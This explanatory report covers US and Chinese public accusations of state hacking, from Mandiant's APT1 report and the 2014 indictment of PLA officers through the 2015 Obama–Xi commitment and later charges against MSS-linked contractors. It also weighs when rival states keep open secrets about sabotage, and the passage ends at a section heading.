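# US and Chinese public accusations of state hacking, the denials that answer them, and the room left for open secrets about sabotage

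## What public attribution, denial and open secrets are

Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state, unit, company or person carried out a cyber operation. The United States first brought criminal charges against a foreign state's hackers in May 2014, when prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers. Since 2020, Chinese firms and state agencies have published their own accusations, mostly against the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers. Each government denies or ignores what the other alleges. *Striking the Right Balance* (Rupp, 2024) describes public attribution as an increasingly popular response among many states, including Russia and China.

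Rival states also have an older habit of knowing about each other's secret operations and saying nothing. An operation is an open secret when many people know which state carried it out but that state does not officially acknowledge it. It is unclear whether two states that accuse each other in public can still keep open secrets, especially about sabotage, where publicity can create pressure to retaliate. The question now extends to AI, because some strategists claim that states will deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

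### Finding the author and naming the author

Technical attribution is the forensic work that links an intrusion to an operator, whether or not anyone publishes the result. It can stop at different levels. A Hoover Institution paper distinguishes the machine that launched an attack, the individual who operated the machine, and the organisation, if any, that directed the individual. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a preprint by Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), uses a similar series of levels that ends with the commander who authorised the operation, and stresses that establishing the answer at one level does not establish it at the next.

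One of their examples is NotPetya, malware that spread out of Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage in 65 countries. When US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020, they had several kinds of evidence, none sufficient alone: a known password-stealing routine, disk-wiping code from the same group's earlier operations, and infrastructure that overlapped with an earlier intrusion. But nobody has publicly documented who approved a weapon that could spread beyond Ukraine. Malik and colleagues also find no public record of how orders for offensive cyber operations pass through China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). An American accusation can therefore name a unit or an individual hacker without identifying who approved the operation.

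Some states also work through hackers outside government. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) uses a ten-step scale from the analyst Jason Healey to describe these relationships. At one end, a government helps to stop the hackers. Further along, it ignores them, encourages them or gives them orders, and at the far end its own cyber forces carry out the hacking together with hired proxies. The less control a government has, the more easily it can deny involvement.

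A government that knows who was behind a hack does not have to say so. UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats the technical, legal and political aspects of attribution as distinct though intertwined. On the political side, Egloff and Smeets write that a government can tell the public, tell the adversary privately, or keep the knowledge to itself and perhaps a few partners.

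### What a government gains and loses by publishing

Egloff and Smeets's framework, written for officials who face that choice, lists six things a government might want from publishing. It may want to set norms by marking some conduct as out of bounds, or to coerce the attacker through shame or by preparing the ground for sanctions. It may want to cause friction, since hackers whose tools become public have to build new ones. Publicity can also prompt potential victims to patch their systems, bring together states that share the same view of a threat, and raise the standing and budget of the agencies that investigated the attack.

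There is little evidence on which of these aims succeed. Egloff and Smeets cite one of the few attempts to measure the effects, a Columbia University student project on nine state-linked hacking groups that outsiders had exposed. Exposure made the groups pause but did not deter them from similar operations. If that holds more widely, friction is a more realistic aim than deterrence.

Against these gains Egloff and Smeets set four groups of considerations, each of which can help or hinder:

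- Intelligence. An accusation reveals something about what the accuser can see, and a group that learns of its watchers may change its methods, go quiet or abandon the operation. The loss is not automatic, because an agency that has prepared for the disclosure can learn from watching the intruder clean up. The government also has to be sure of its evidence.
- Severity. Espionage makes a poor case for setting norms, because most states practise it and international law hardly regulates it in peacetime. Some attackers also welcome the publicity.
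- The geopolitical situation. An attacker may read a public accusation that follows private warnings as an escalation, and publicity can tie the accusing government's hands. Timing matters as well: US prosecutors unsealed the 2014 indictment while the two governments were preparing a presidential summit.
- Handling and follow-up. Publishing makes it easier to rally allies or to raise the matter at the United Nations. It also invites a counter-response, and a government that accuses often makes accusation a legitimate tool for everyone else. The Chinese reports since 2020 fit that last warning, though the fit does not prove that American practice caused them.

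Silence also carries a risk in this framework, because other states may take long tolerance of some conduct as a sign that it is legitimate. A victim that says nothing about sabotage may therefore help make it normal, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that open secrets will keep the peace.

Egloff and Smeets examine a Dutch case. In April 2018 Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a parked car outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Netherlands expelled them but told the public nothing until October. The evidence came from the car rather than from a tap inside Russian systems, so publishing it did little harm to intelligence gathering. The Dutch and British governments spent those months gathering support, and within a day of the announcement seventeen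 other states and two international organisations had backed them and the United States. For six months, both Russia and the Netherlands knew about the operation but kept publicly silent while the Dutch government decided whether and how to disclose it.

### The instruments and the agencies

A government that decides to publish has several instruments to choose from:

- An indictment is a formal criminal charge against named people, which the US Department of Justice obtains from a grand jury.
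- In a joint advisory several agencies, often from several countries, describe an intruder's methods to the people who run networks and say whom the intruder works for.
- A sanction freezes a target's assets and bars business with it; in the United States the Treasury imposes it.
- In a domain seizure the Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) take over, with a court's permission, internet addresses that the hackers use.
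- In an agency report a government body sets out its findings under its own name, as the NSA did when it tied the exploitation of a software flaw to Russian military intelligence.
- A wanted notice gives the names, and often the faces, of suspects and asks the public for information; the FBI issues these in the United States and the police in China.

Chinese accusations have come mainly as agency reports and, more recently, wanted notices. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) publishes many of the reports, often with Chinese security companies. The MSS also publishes accusations, and Foreign Ministry spokespeople repeat them and answer the American ones. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, usually issues advisories jointly with the FBI and the NSA.

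Some of these bodies both make accusations and face them. The NSA issues warnings about Chinese hackers under its own name, while Chinese reports usually blame the NSA's former hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO). The MSS publishes accusations, and US prosecutors have charged its officers. Each service has reason to expose the other's methods but also to hide how it learned them. The two governments also disagree about what attribution is for. A joint American and Chinese study by Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022) concluded that the two countries' different understandings of attribution were increasingly harming their relations.

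The accused government can issue a blanket denial, which is a standing refusal to admit any operation, made in general terms that do not address the evidence in the case. Or it can give a non-response, which neither confirms nor denies the charge, or answers it only with a counter-accusation. Both look evasive, but a government that always uses the same one gives observers no differences between its responses to interpret. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, quote the former State Department lawyer Alexandra Perina, who argues that once a government denies some accusations, its refusal to comment on others starts to look like confirmation.

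### Espionage, pre-positioning and sabotage

The kind of hacking a government accuses its rival of matters as much as how it makes the accusation. Espionage takes information from a system, while sabotage deliberately disrupts, degrades or destroys one. Pre-positioning falls between the two. The intruder gains and keeps access to a system to be able to disrupt it later, but may never do so.

All three can begin the same way. Someone who holds an administrator's password at a power company can copy documents or switch equipment off, and the traces of the break-in may look alike in either case. Investigators have to infer the purpose from what the intruder does next and from the choice of target. A water utility, for example, holds few secrets worth years of work. Such inferences are usually weaker than the forensic evidence linking the break-in to an operator, so a government can be confident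 about who broke in but much less confident about why.

Completed sabotage removes that doubt, but the malware can spread beyond its target to people who have no obligation to either government to keep it secret. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, also infected computers in the United States and many other countries. Its destructive code did not run on those computers, but companies spent millions of dollars removing the malware, according to Egloff and Smeets.

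### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

The best-known case of adversaries sharing a secret comes from the Korean War. In late 1951 and early 1952, American intelligence agencies concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union were already fighting each other over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. The Soviet government had hidden the deployment, though it had good reason to expect that the Americans would notice. When the Americans did notice, they hid it too. The American documents were released half a century later, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019). Former Soviet pilots had by then described their two years of air combat in interviews in the early 1990s, as *Book Review* (Arbitter, 2020) recounts.

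Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), the book both reviewers discuss, attributes the silence to a shared fear of a larger war. Leaders in a limited conflict face two dangers: hawks at home may demand retaliation, and each side may wrongly assume the worst of the other. Secrecy eases the first danger on both sides. As long as American voters do not know that Soviet pilots are shooting at Americans, a president can decide how to respond without public pressure for revenge, and Soviet leaders need not publicly defend an intervention they have never admitted. Secrecy eases the second danger because sending pilots shows the other side that a state cares about the outcome, while hiding them shows that it is holding back from an open challenge.

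Carson calls this collusion, but he mostly means tacit cooperation, in which each side sees what the other is doing and does not expose it. This requires no agreement. He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. The rivals can see each other backstage while the public sees only the stage, and both have an interest in keeping the war that the public sees small. An intervention can therefore stay "secret" long after every government involved has found out. Winter-Levy, again drawing on Perina, adds that states have a legal reason not to admit an intervention, because acts that a state refuses to acknowledge cannot count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law.

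Carson's theory may apply only partly to cyber operations between the United States and China. Carson built it on limited wars, which Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, another review, describes as conflicts where the outside powers hold back part of their capabilities. The United States and China are not at war, although the fear of starting a war may have a similar effect to the wish to keep one limited. Carson mentions cyber operations only in passing, as a possible successor to early air power and submarines, which also let states use force anonymously. The Soviet pilots were also fighting over a third country, far from American voters, whereas sabotage of a power grid or a data centre happens at home, where the public can see the damage even if nobody says who caused it. Staying silent about the sabotage would therefore also require a cover story for the damage.

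Winter-Levy raises two further objections that are relevant to the US and China. The book barely covers the differences between democracies and autocracies, or how freely journalists can work in each. The American government has much less control over what its press prints than the Chinese government does. The book also covers only briefly the commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators that have made exposure of covert action far more common than it was in 1951.

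### Denials that nobody believes

Cormac and Aldrich answer the objection about exposure by arguing that many covert operations worked even though they were never plausibly deniable. The usual definition of covert action requires plausible deniability, meaning that the sponsor stays hidden and can credibly deny its role if somebody finds out. The US National Security Council wrote that requirement into policy in 1948. According to Cormac and Aldrich, the operations that never met it were alike in that their sponsors did not acknowledge them, however visible they were.

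By 1964, British officials distinguished between "untraceable" and "deniable" operations. An operation was untraceable if nobody would suspect Britain, or at worst nobody could prove its role. It was only deniable if evidence pointed to Britain but ministers judged that they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. British covert action against Egyptian interests in Yemen was so visible that President Nasser sent the people running it a Christmas card.

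Sometimes a state wants its denials to be disbelieved. Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria was partly meant, according to Cormac and Aldrich, to show resolve to Iran, which worked only if nobody believed the Israeli denials. In other cases, non-acknowledgement helped both sides avoid escalation. Dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria in February 2018, and the crisis passed partly because neither side had to acknowledge what had happened. Cormac and Aldrich also warn that operations surrounded by rumour are hard to control, and that the rumours can raise tension over the years even if each episode ends quietly.

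All this evidence is subject to selection bias, because historians can study only the operations that came to light, and a scholar who looks for secrets that helped to contain a crisis will find the ones that did. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, also challenges explanations that begin from the management of risk. He argues that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences on which a state's power depends. If he is right, a government will keep a rival's secret only while the secret suits the story it is telling at home, and a government that has built its policy toward China or the United States around a hostile rival may prefer to publish the secret.

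### Four conditions and two forms

None of these works offers a checklist for a tolerated open secret, but together their cases suggest four conditions.

1. Both sides know. The victim has to identify the attacker with some confidence, and each side has to realise that the other knows. A victim that mistakes sabotage for an accident is not tolerating anything.
2. Neither side speaks publicly. The attacker does not claim the operation and the victim does not expose it.
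3. Third parties cannot force publicity. In 1951 few outsiders could see who was flying over North Korea. In cyberspace security companies, allied services and other victims may hold the same evidence. Egloff and Smeets give the example of a French espionage operation that Canadian intelligence and the Russian company Kaspersky were both tracking. Security companies often keep a victim's name to themselves, they add, but the media do not.
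4. The victim limits its response. It may retaliate in secret, but if the exchange keeps growing, sooner or later the public will notice and the silence will have achieved nothing.

The strict form of an open secret, mutual silence, meets all four conditions. Attacker and victim both know about the attack, and neither speaks publicly. In the loose form, accusation without retaliation, the victim accuses, the attacker denies, and neither escalates. This form does not meet the second condition, and the third hardly matters because the victim has made the attack public, so it depends entirely on the fourth.

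Carson's argument supports the strict form much better than the loose form. A government that announces an attack creates the domestic pressure that silence would have prevented. A denial can still help after an accusation by sparing the attacker from having to defend the operation openly, and an indictment or a sanction may let the victim's leaders show that they have responded without striking back. Many of Cormac and Aldrich's cases, in which the operations were visible and the denials unconvincing, are closer to the loose form.

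Either form leaves room for private acknowledgement, an often indirect admission that one government makes to the other but not to the public. War on the Rocks' *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2016) distinguishes the secrecy an attacker needs while preparing an operation from the later political choice of whether to claim it, privately or publicly. A government can use a private claim to threaten the other without telling the public in either country.

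Routine US and Chinese accusations are strong evidence against mutual silence, but much weaker evidence against the loose form, which includes accusation. But restraint after an accusation of espionage is weak evidence about sabotage, because governments expect rivals to spy on them and may react quite differently when a rival breaks something.

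## 2013 to 2016: the first indictment of Chinese officers and the Obama–Xi commitment

### A private report on Unit 61398

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years before 2013, usually without evidence that outsiders could check. Much of the evidence that outsiders could check came from Mandiant, an American company that investigates break-ins for the victims. In 2010 its analysts wrote that the Chinese government might authorise the intrusions they saw, but that nobody could determine how involved it was. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) dropped that caution and identified one group of hackers as Unit 61398 of the PLA. The group had broken into at least 141 organisations since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. Mandiant called it APT1, after "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time.

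The technical evidence placed the hackers in Shanghai. Over two years, Mandiant watched them log in to their attack servers 1,905 times. The keyboard was set to simplified Chinese in 97% of those sessions, and 817 of the 832 internet addresses behind the sessions traced to China. The hackers also used a relay tool to reach their victims, and 613 of the 614 addresses in that traffic belonged to four blocks of Shanghai addresses. Mandiant traced the group to four large networks in the city, two of which served the Pudong New Area.

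Public documents showed that the army's Unit 61398 operated in the same district, from a twelve-storey building on Datong Road in Pudong. The unit recruited people with training in network operations and good English, which fits a group with 87% of its victims in English-speaking countries. An internal memo from the state-owned company China Telecom, which Mandiant found online, discussed fibre-optic lines for the unit. The memo also identified the unit as the 2nd Bureau of the General Staff's 3rd Department, the PLA's signals intelligence arm.

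The published addresses led only to the district, not to the building, so Mandiant tied the hackers to the unit by matching their location, task and size. It conceded that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers could instead have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, but considered this unlikely. The case against the unit is therefore strong, but the evidence about who gave the orders is weaker. Mandiant had no order to show, and inferred that senior Communist Party members were involved because the party controls the army.

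Mandiant used only unclassified material, which made its report useful to politicians. An official who knew the same facts from NSA intercepts could not have published them without showing China what the NSA could see, but could safely agree with a company. The chairs of both congressional intelligence committees did so within two weeks. Mike Rogers called the report "completely consistent" with what his committee had been seeing, and Dianne Feinstein called its findings "essentially correct". Rogers had already denounced Chinese economic espionage at a hearing in 2011, but now he had evidence he could cite. In May 2013 the Pentagon's annual report to Congress directly accused the Chinese government and military. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) argues that such exposure gave the US government momentum to confront Beijing. FireEye had bought Mandiant by then, so it was judging its own influence,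 but the order of events fits its account.

### Snowden and Beijing's counter-argument

The momentum lasted about four months, until June 2013, when newspapers were publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, as President Obama met President Xi Jinping in California with hacking high on the agenda. Commentators in *Flight to Hong Kong muddies hacking waters* (2013) warned that the leaks could weaken the American bargaining position. On 23 June the South China Morning Post, citing documents it had not verified, reported that the NSA had been hacking computers in Hong Kong and mainland China since 2009. Snowden told the paper that the agency broke into large internet routers, which gave it access to the communications of hundreds of thousands of computers at once. According to The China Story's *Hacking*, the state news agency Xinhua replied that the United States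 had played the innocent victim while being the "biggest villain in our age".

Snowden's documents let Chinese officials accuse the United States using its own records, without publishing any technical attribution or revealing how well their own agencies could detect an intruder. Until then they could only deny American charges or call them unprofessional. In May 2014 the Internet Media Research Center, a Chinese state body, released *America's Global Surveillance Record*, which described China as a main target of American spying and listed state leaders, ministries, banks and the technology company Huawei among the victims. The report took its examples from Der Spiegel's reporting on the leaked documents. The centre also claimed that a months-long Chinese investigation had confirmed the spying, according to Inquirer's *China calls on US to stop 'unscrupulous' spying* (2014).

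The leaks helped Beijing by making the United States look hypocritical, though they did not rebut anything in Mandiant's report. This worked as long as Washington seemed to object to spying in general. The United States responded by objecting only to spying for commercial profit.

### The indictment of May 2014

On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398: Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui. Prosecutors had filed the indictment, *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (United States District Court, 2014), under seal on 1 May. They accused Wang, Sun and Wen of hacking, or trying to hack, five companies and a trade union. They accused Huang and Gu of supporting the other three, for instance by managing internet domains and testing decoy emails. In each case the hacking coincided with business or a dispute involving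 China.

| Victim | Its dealings with China | What prosecutors alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Building four nuclear plants for a state company and negotiating over more | Sun took designs for pipes in May 2010, and later executives' emails about negotiating strategy |
| SolarWorld | Leading a trade case against Chinese solar manufacturers | Wen and an accomplice took thousands of files in 2012, including production costs and lawyers' advice |
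| U.S. Steel | Fighting trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | Sun sent decoy emails two weeks before a ruling in 2010; Wang took the names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers |
| Allegheny Technologies | In a joint venture, and a trade dispute, with a state steel company | Wen took more than 7,000 employees' passwords the day after a joint board meeting in Shanghai |
| United Steelworkers | Campaigning against Chinese trade practices | Wen took senior staff's emails on the day of one public appeal and two days after another |
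| Alcoa | In a partnership with a state aluminium company | Sun sent decoy emails to about 19 senior employees in 2008; unidentified people later took 2,907 messages |

The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers*, lists 31 counts, each against all five men. One is for conspiracy, eight are for breaking into computers to obtain information for commercial advantage, six are for identity theft, one is for economic espionage, and one is for theft of trade secrets. The remaining fourteen are for sending code with intent to damage computers. American law counts any impairment of a system's integrity as damage, so these counts don't require sabotage, and the malware that prosecutors described opened back doors for theft.

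Commercial espionage can closely resemble preparation for sabotage. The computers on Wang's list included some that controlled physical access to U.S. Steel's buildings and others used for emergency response, and a saboteur would have wanted the same list. The surrounding trade dispute is the main reason for reading the intrusion as commercial.

Prosecutors attached photographs of the men to the indictment and listed their acts by date, down to the names of the files they sent to victims' machines. Charts covered the internet domains that the hackers used to control their malware. At one provider, they usually switched the domains on at the start of the Shanghai working day and off at lunchtime, in the evening and at weekends. The indictment also supports Mandiant's report. It gives the same address on Datong Road, and Wang's alias, UglyGorilla, is one of the three online identities Mandiant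 exposed. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) dates that report to 19 February 2013. The conspirators changed the registration details of several of their domains on about 20 February, according to the United States District Court filing. The hacking continued despite the exposure, and in April 2014 one of them was setting up a new domain.

Speaking for the FBI, Anderson (2014) said in *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* that the government was turning to criminal charges because diplomacy and public exposure had failed. Carlin, the Justice Department's national security chief, gave another reason in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks at the Press*, saying that Chinese officials had repeatedly challenged the Americans to produce evidence that could stand up in court, and that the indictment did so. No court has tested that evidence, and prosecutors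 described what each officer did far more fully than how they knew it, which they would have had to prove only at a trial. Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, saw little chance that China would ever hand the men over, but reported that officials hoped the charges would make younger hackers who wanted to visit the United States hesitate.

### Why only commercial theft

In *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*, Holder put the American distinction most plainly, repeating Obama's assurance that the United States does not collect intelligence to give American companies a competitive advantage. He did not say that it refrains from spying on foreign governments or companies for other reasons, and such a claim would not have been credible after Snowden's disclosures. Segal describes this distinction as an attempt to separate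 "good spying", the political and military espionage that every country practises, from "bad spying", the theft of intellectual property to benefit particular firms. An indictment for political espionage would have condemned the NSA's own work and invited China to charge American officers in return.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds. A trade union has no products for a Chinese rival to copy, and its emails about lobbying Congress would have interested a trade ministry at least as much as a steelmaker. For many of the thefts, prosecutors described how a Chinese competitor could have used the files but did not show that one had received them. Their best evidence of a commercial link was that Chinese firms had hired the unit for computer work. One state steel company had Huang build a "secret" database of information about the iron and steel industries, including American companies.

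The Justice Department also went beyond commercial secrets. A few months later it charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of data on American military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Most governments would regard such data as an ordinary intelligence target. But Su was not an officer, and he later pleaded guilty in an American court.

### China's denial and the lost channel

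China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded on the day the indictment was announced with a statement, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014). The ministry called the charges fabricated, demanded their withdrawal, and accused the United States of large-scale hacking and wiretapping against Chinese institutions, companies and individuals. It also suspended the China–US Cyber Working Group, where officials from the two countries discussed such disputes. China summoned the American ambassador and military attaché, and a defence ministry spokesman cited Snowden as proof of American "hypocrisy and double standards", as South China Morning Post's *China summons US ambassador and military attaché over indictments* reported.

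This blanket denial and counter-accusation did not address any of the dated acts in the indictment. The denial was also narrower than it first appears. The ministry said that the government, the military and their personnel had never taken part in "cyber theft of trade secrets", but it did not say that they had never spied. Each government had thus denied stealing for companies without denying its other espionage. But China did not accept the distinction as a rule of conduct. In June 2014 Vice Foreign Minister Li Baodong complained, in remarks that Segal quotes, of a country that had drawn lines "out of its selfish interests".

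China's response was mild for a government whose officers had just appeared on wanted posters. American technology companies in China came under more pressure, which Segal attributes partly to the NSA revelations, but China did not announce charges of its own. The episode therefore comes close to accusation without retaliation. But the two sides lost the working group, where they could have spoken privately. Segal thought this was bad for both, since they shared an interest in keeping third parties from attacking critical infrastructure and needed a dedicated channel to make progress.

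### The theft of personnel records

In 2015 the United States disclosed that intruders had broken into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees. The intruders obtained the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The Washington Times (2015) reported that American intelligence agencies blamed the Chinese, but that administration officials had still not formally accused China by late September. Some American officials described the theft as fair intelligence work.

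That restraint follows from the position Holder had taken a year earlier. Personnel records help a foreign intelligence service identify and recruit officials, but they do not give companies a commercial advantage. If Washington had indicted Chinese officers for taking them, it would have given up the distinction between espionage and commercial theft that its complaints depended on.

The case met some of the conditions for mutual silence. The American government believed it knew who was responsible, but it did not formally accuse China and kept any response out of public view. It could not hide the breach itself, because the victims were millions of its own employees, and the press soon reported that the agencies had concluded China was responsible. The public therefore knew about the theft and had a good idea who was behind it, which made it an open secret in the ordinary sense. This was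 closer to mutual silence than the indictment was, but the government withheld only the attacker's name, and only in its formal statements.

The motive also differs from the one in Carson's theory, where rivals keep quiet because they fear a larger war. Here the victim had an interest in keeping the practice legitimate so that it could use it too. It would have the same reason to keep quiet about sabotage only if it also wanted to be able to use sabotage itself.

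### The commitment of September 2015

Commercial theft had meanwhile become an issue between the two presidents. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions against people and companies involved in serious cyber attacks. By late summer newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese targets. On 16 September, nine days before Xi's visit to the White House, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

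On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, with the aim of giving companies or industries a competitive advantage (TheBlaze, *China and U.S. Reach Agreement to Prevent Cybercrime, Protect Intellectual Property*, 2015). The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity, to cooperate in investigations as far as their own laws allowed, and to review how well this worked in a high-level dialogue twice a year. Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place, according to Spetalnick and Martina's *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (2015).

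Some press reports made the deal sound like a general truce. The Washington Times described it as an agreement not to conduct "cyberattacks", but the text is much narrower:

- It does not mention political or military espionage, so it would have permitted the OPM theft.
- It prohibits commercial theft only where the intent is to help companies. A government that takes a company's designs for its armed forces can say that it has kept its word.
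- It covers only the hacking that a government carries out or "knowingly" supports, which leaves room to disown contractors and freelancers.
- It does not cover pre-positioning or sabotage. The two governments separately welcomed a United Nations report of July 2015 that recommended voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but they made no direct promise to each other on the subject.

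The commitment also required no admissions. China had always denied stealing trade secrets for its companies, so it could promise not to do so without retracting its denials. Xi, speaking beside Obama, referred only to cybercrime and avoided the subject of state espionage. The public accusation had led to an agreement about future conduct, but the two governments still gave contradictory accounts of the past.

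### FireEye's count and what might explain it

The best public evidence on whether Chinese conduct changed is FireEye's study of June 2016. Its analysts reviewed the activity between early 2013 and May 2016 of 72 groups that they suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. They drew on the company's investigations, its monitoring service and data from its security products. They counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network from outside, and found 262 compromises, 182 of them on the networks of American organisations and 80 in 25 other countries.

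FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the monthly compromises FireEye saw fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers took the drop as a sign that China was keeping its pledge. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected that somebody had arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

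Obama signed the order threatening sanctions in April 2015, too late to have started the decline. The threat may have helped sustain the decline, and it fits the further drop that September better than any other explanation. The indictment fits the start of the decline much better, since prosecutors announced it in May 2014 and the numbers began to fall within weeks. The timing is suggestive, but there is only one such turning point, and other things were changing in China at the same time.

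Xi had been campaigning against corruption since early 2013, including against officers who used state resources for their own ends. A military unit that did paid work for a steel company was an obvious target whatever American prosecutors did. Xi also took personal charge of a new internet security body in February 2014. The largest reform gathered the PLA's cyber forces into a new Strategic Support Force on the last day of 2015. Much of the decline had already happened by then, though preparations for the reform may have disrupted operations earlier. According to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016), American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye in linking the decline to Xi's own policies. FireEye attributed it to a combination of the reforms, public exposure and American pressure.

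Better concealment is the hardest explanation to test, because FireEye could count only what it detected, mostly among its own customers. Mandiant's 2013 report predicted that Unit 61398 would change its methods in response and become harder to track. FireEye describes one group that began replacing its tools, probably because a report in late 2014 had exposed one of its most common ones. Some of the replacements had features to avoid detection, but the group also kept using some of the exposed tools. Another group changed nothing for two years. FireEye found no coordinated shift in tactics across the 72 groups, which is evidence against concealment being the whole explanation. However, a group that hid well enough would not have appeared in the data.

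Some hackers seem to have moved on to other targets. One group stopped breaking into several American organisations and was later found operating in Taiwan, India and Japan. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky told Reuters of a burst of new espionage against Russian agencies and technology firms, by groups whose tools relied on Chinese characters. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including a US aerospace firm and makers of semiconductors. Some of the material they sought, such as navigation software, could have been useful to either an army or a manufacturer. FireEye pointed out that nobody could tell whether the espionage was military or commercial, and so whether it broke the commitment, without seeing how the thieves used the material.

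## 2017 to 2025: US charges against state security officers and contractors

### From soldiers to contractors

After the charges of 2014, American prosecutors did not bring another case over Chinese hacking for more than three years. In August 2017, authorities in Los Angeles arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese national, and charged him with hacking three companies. He had used a rare type of malware also linked to the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, point out that prosecutors mentioned the malware in the charges but not the OPM theft, which the US government was still treating as traditional espionage.

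In November 2017 prosecutors charged three people at Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with stealing business data from Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble. The United States had first asked the Chinese government for help, as the 2015 commitment provided, and received "no meaningful response", according to Goldsmith and Williams (2018) in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. Security researchers had already linked Boyusec to the MSS, but the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* did not mention any ministry. Hinck and Maurer think the omission left Beijing free to deny involvement. Boyusec disbanded a month later. China may have taken the chance to close an embarrassing operation without admitting to it, though the company also had its own reasons to disband.

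In late 2018, during a trade war, US prosecutors dropped their earlier caution about accusing the Chinese government. In October they charged two officers of the Ministry of State Security's Jiangsu bureau, and hackers the officers had recruited, over the theft of aircraft engine designs. In December they charged two members of a hacking group called APT10 and linked them to the ministry's Tianjin bureau. APT10's thefts had continued into 2018, and the United States formally accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment. Boyusec's thefts had also continued past September 2015, but prosecutors had not accused any government in that case, and only a government could break the commitment.

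By May 2019, Hinck and Maurer had counted 24 US cases since 2014 against 93 foreigners they had reason to link to state hacking or influence operations. Seven concerned Chinese hackers. The table lists the main Chinese cases from 2017 on.

| Case | Date | People charged | Employer | Alleged conduct | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec | Nov 2017 | 3 | Boyusec | Stole business data from three companies, 2011–2017 | None |
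| APT10 | Dec 2018 | 2 | Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin | Broke into IT service providers and more than 45 technology companies, 2006–2018 | None |
| Equifax | Feb 2020 | 4 | The PLA's 54th Research Institute | Took personal data on about 145 million Americans | None |
| APT41 | Sept 2020 | 7 | Chengdu 404 (3), a Malaysian gaming company (2), not stated (2) | Broke into more than 100 organisations; ransomware; theft from video game companies | 2, in Malaysia |
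| APT40 | July 2021 | 4 | The MSS's Hainan department (3), its front company (1) | Stole trade secrets and medical research in a dozen countries, 2011–2018 | None announced |
| APT31 | March 2024 | 7 | Not stated; part of a programme of the MSS's Hubei department | Sent over 10,000 malicious emails to critics, politicians and companies | None announced |
| i-Soon and APT27 | March 2025 | 12 | i-Soon (8), Ministry of Public Security (2), freelancers (2) | Hacked for Chinese agencies, or hacked first and looked for a buyer | None |

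Prosecutors described only nine of these 39 people as members of the armed forces, the MSS or the police. Most of the others worked for companies or for themselves. After the APT41 charges, CyberScoop quoted Mandiant analyst John Hultquist as saying that intelligence services use such criminals because they are "an expedient, cost-effective, and deniable capability". One APT41 defendant had allegedly told a colleague that he was "very close" to the MSS, which is much weaker evidence of state direction than an officer's rank.

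Some researchers attributed the return of Chinese commercial hacking in 2017 and 2018 to a shift of the work from the PLA to the MSS. The charges broadly fit that account, but the army's hacking continued. The four soldiers in the Equifax case broke into the credit-reporting company in 2017, more than a year after the reorganisation of the PLA's cyber forces. The table also records only what prosecutors could prove and chose to publish, often years after the events, so it does not reliably show how China divided the work in any given year.

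### What the United States now objects to

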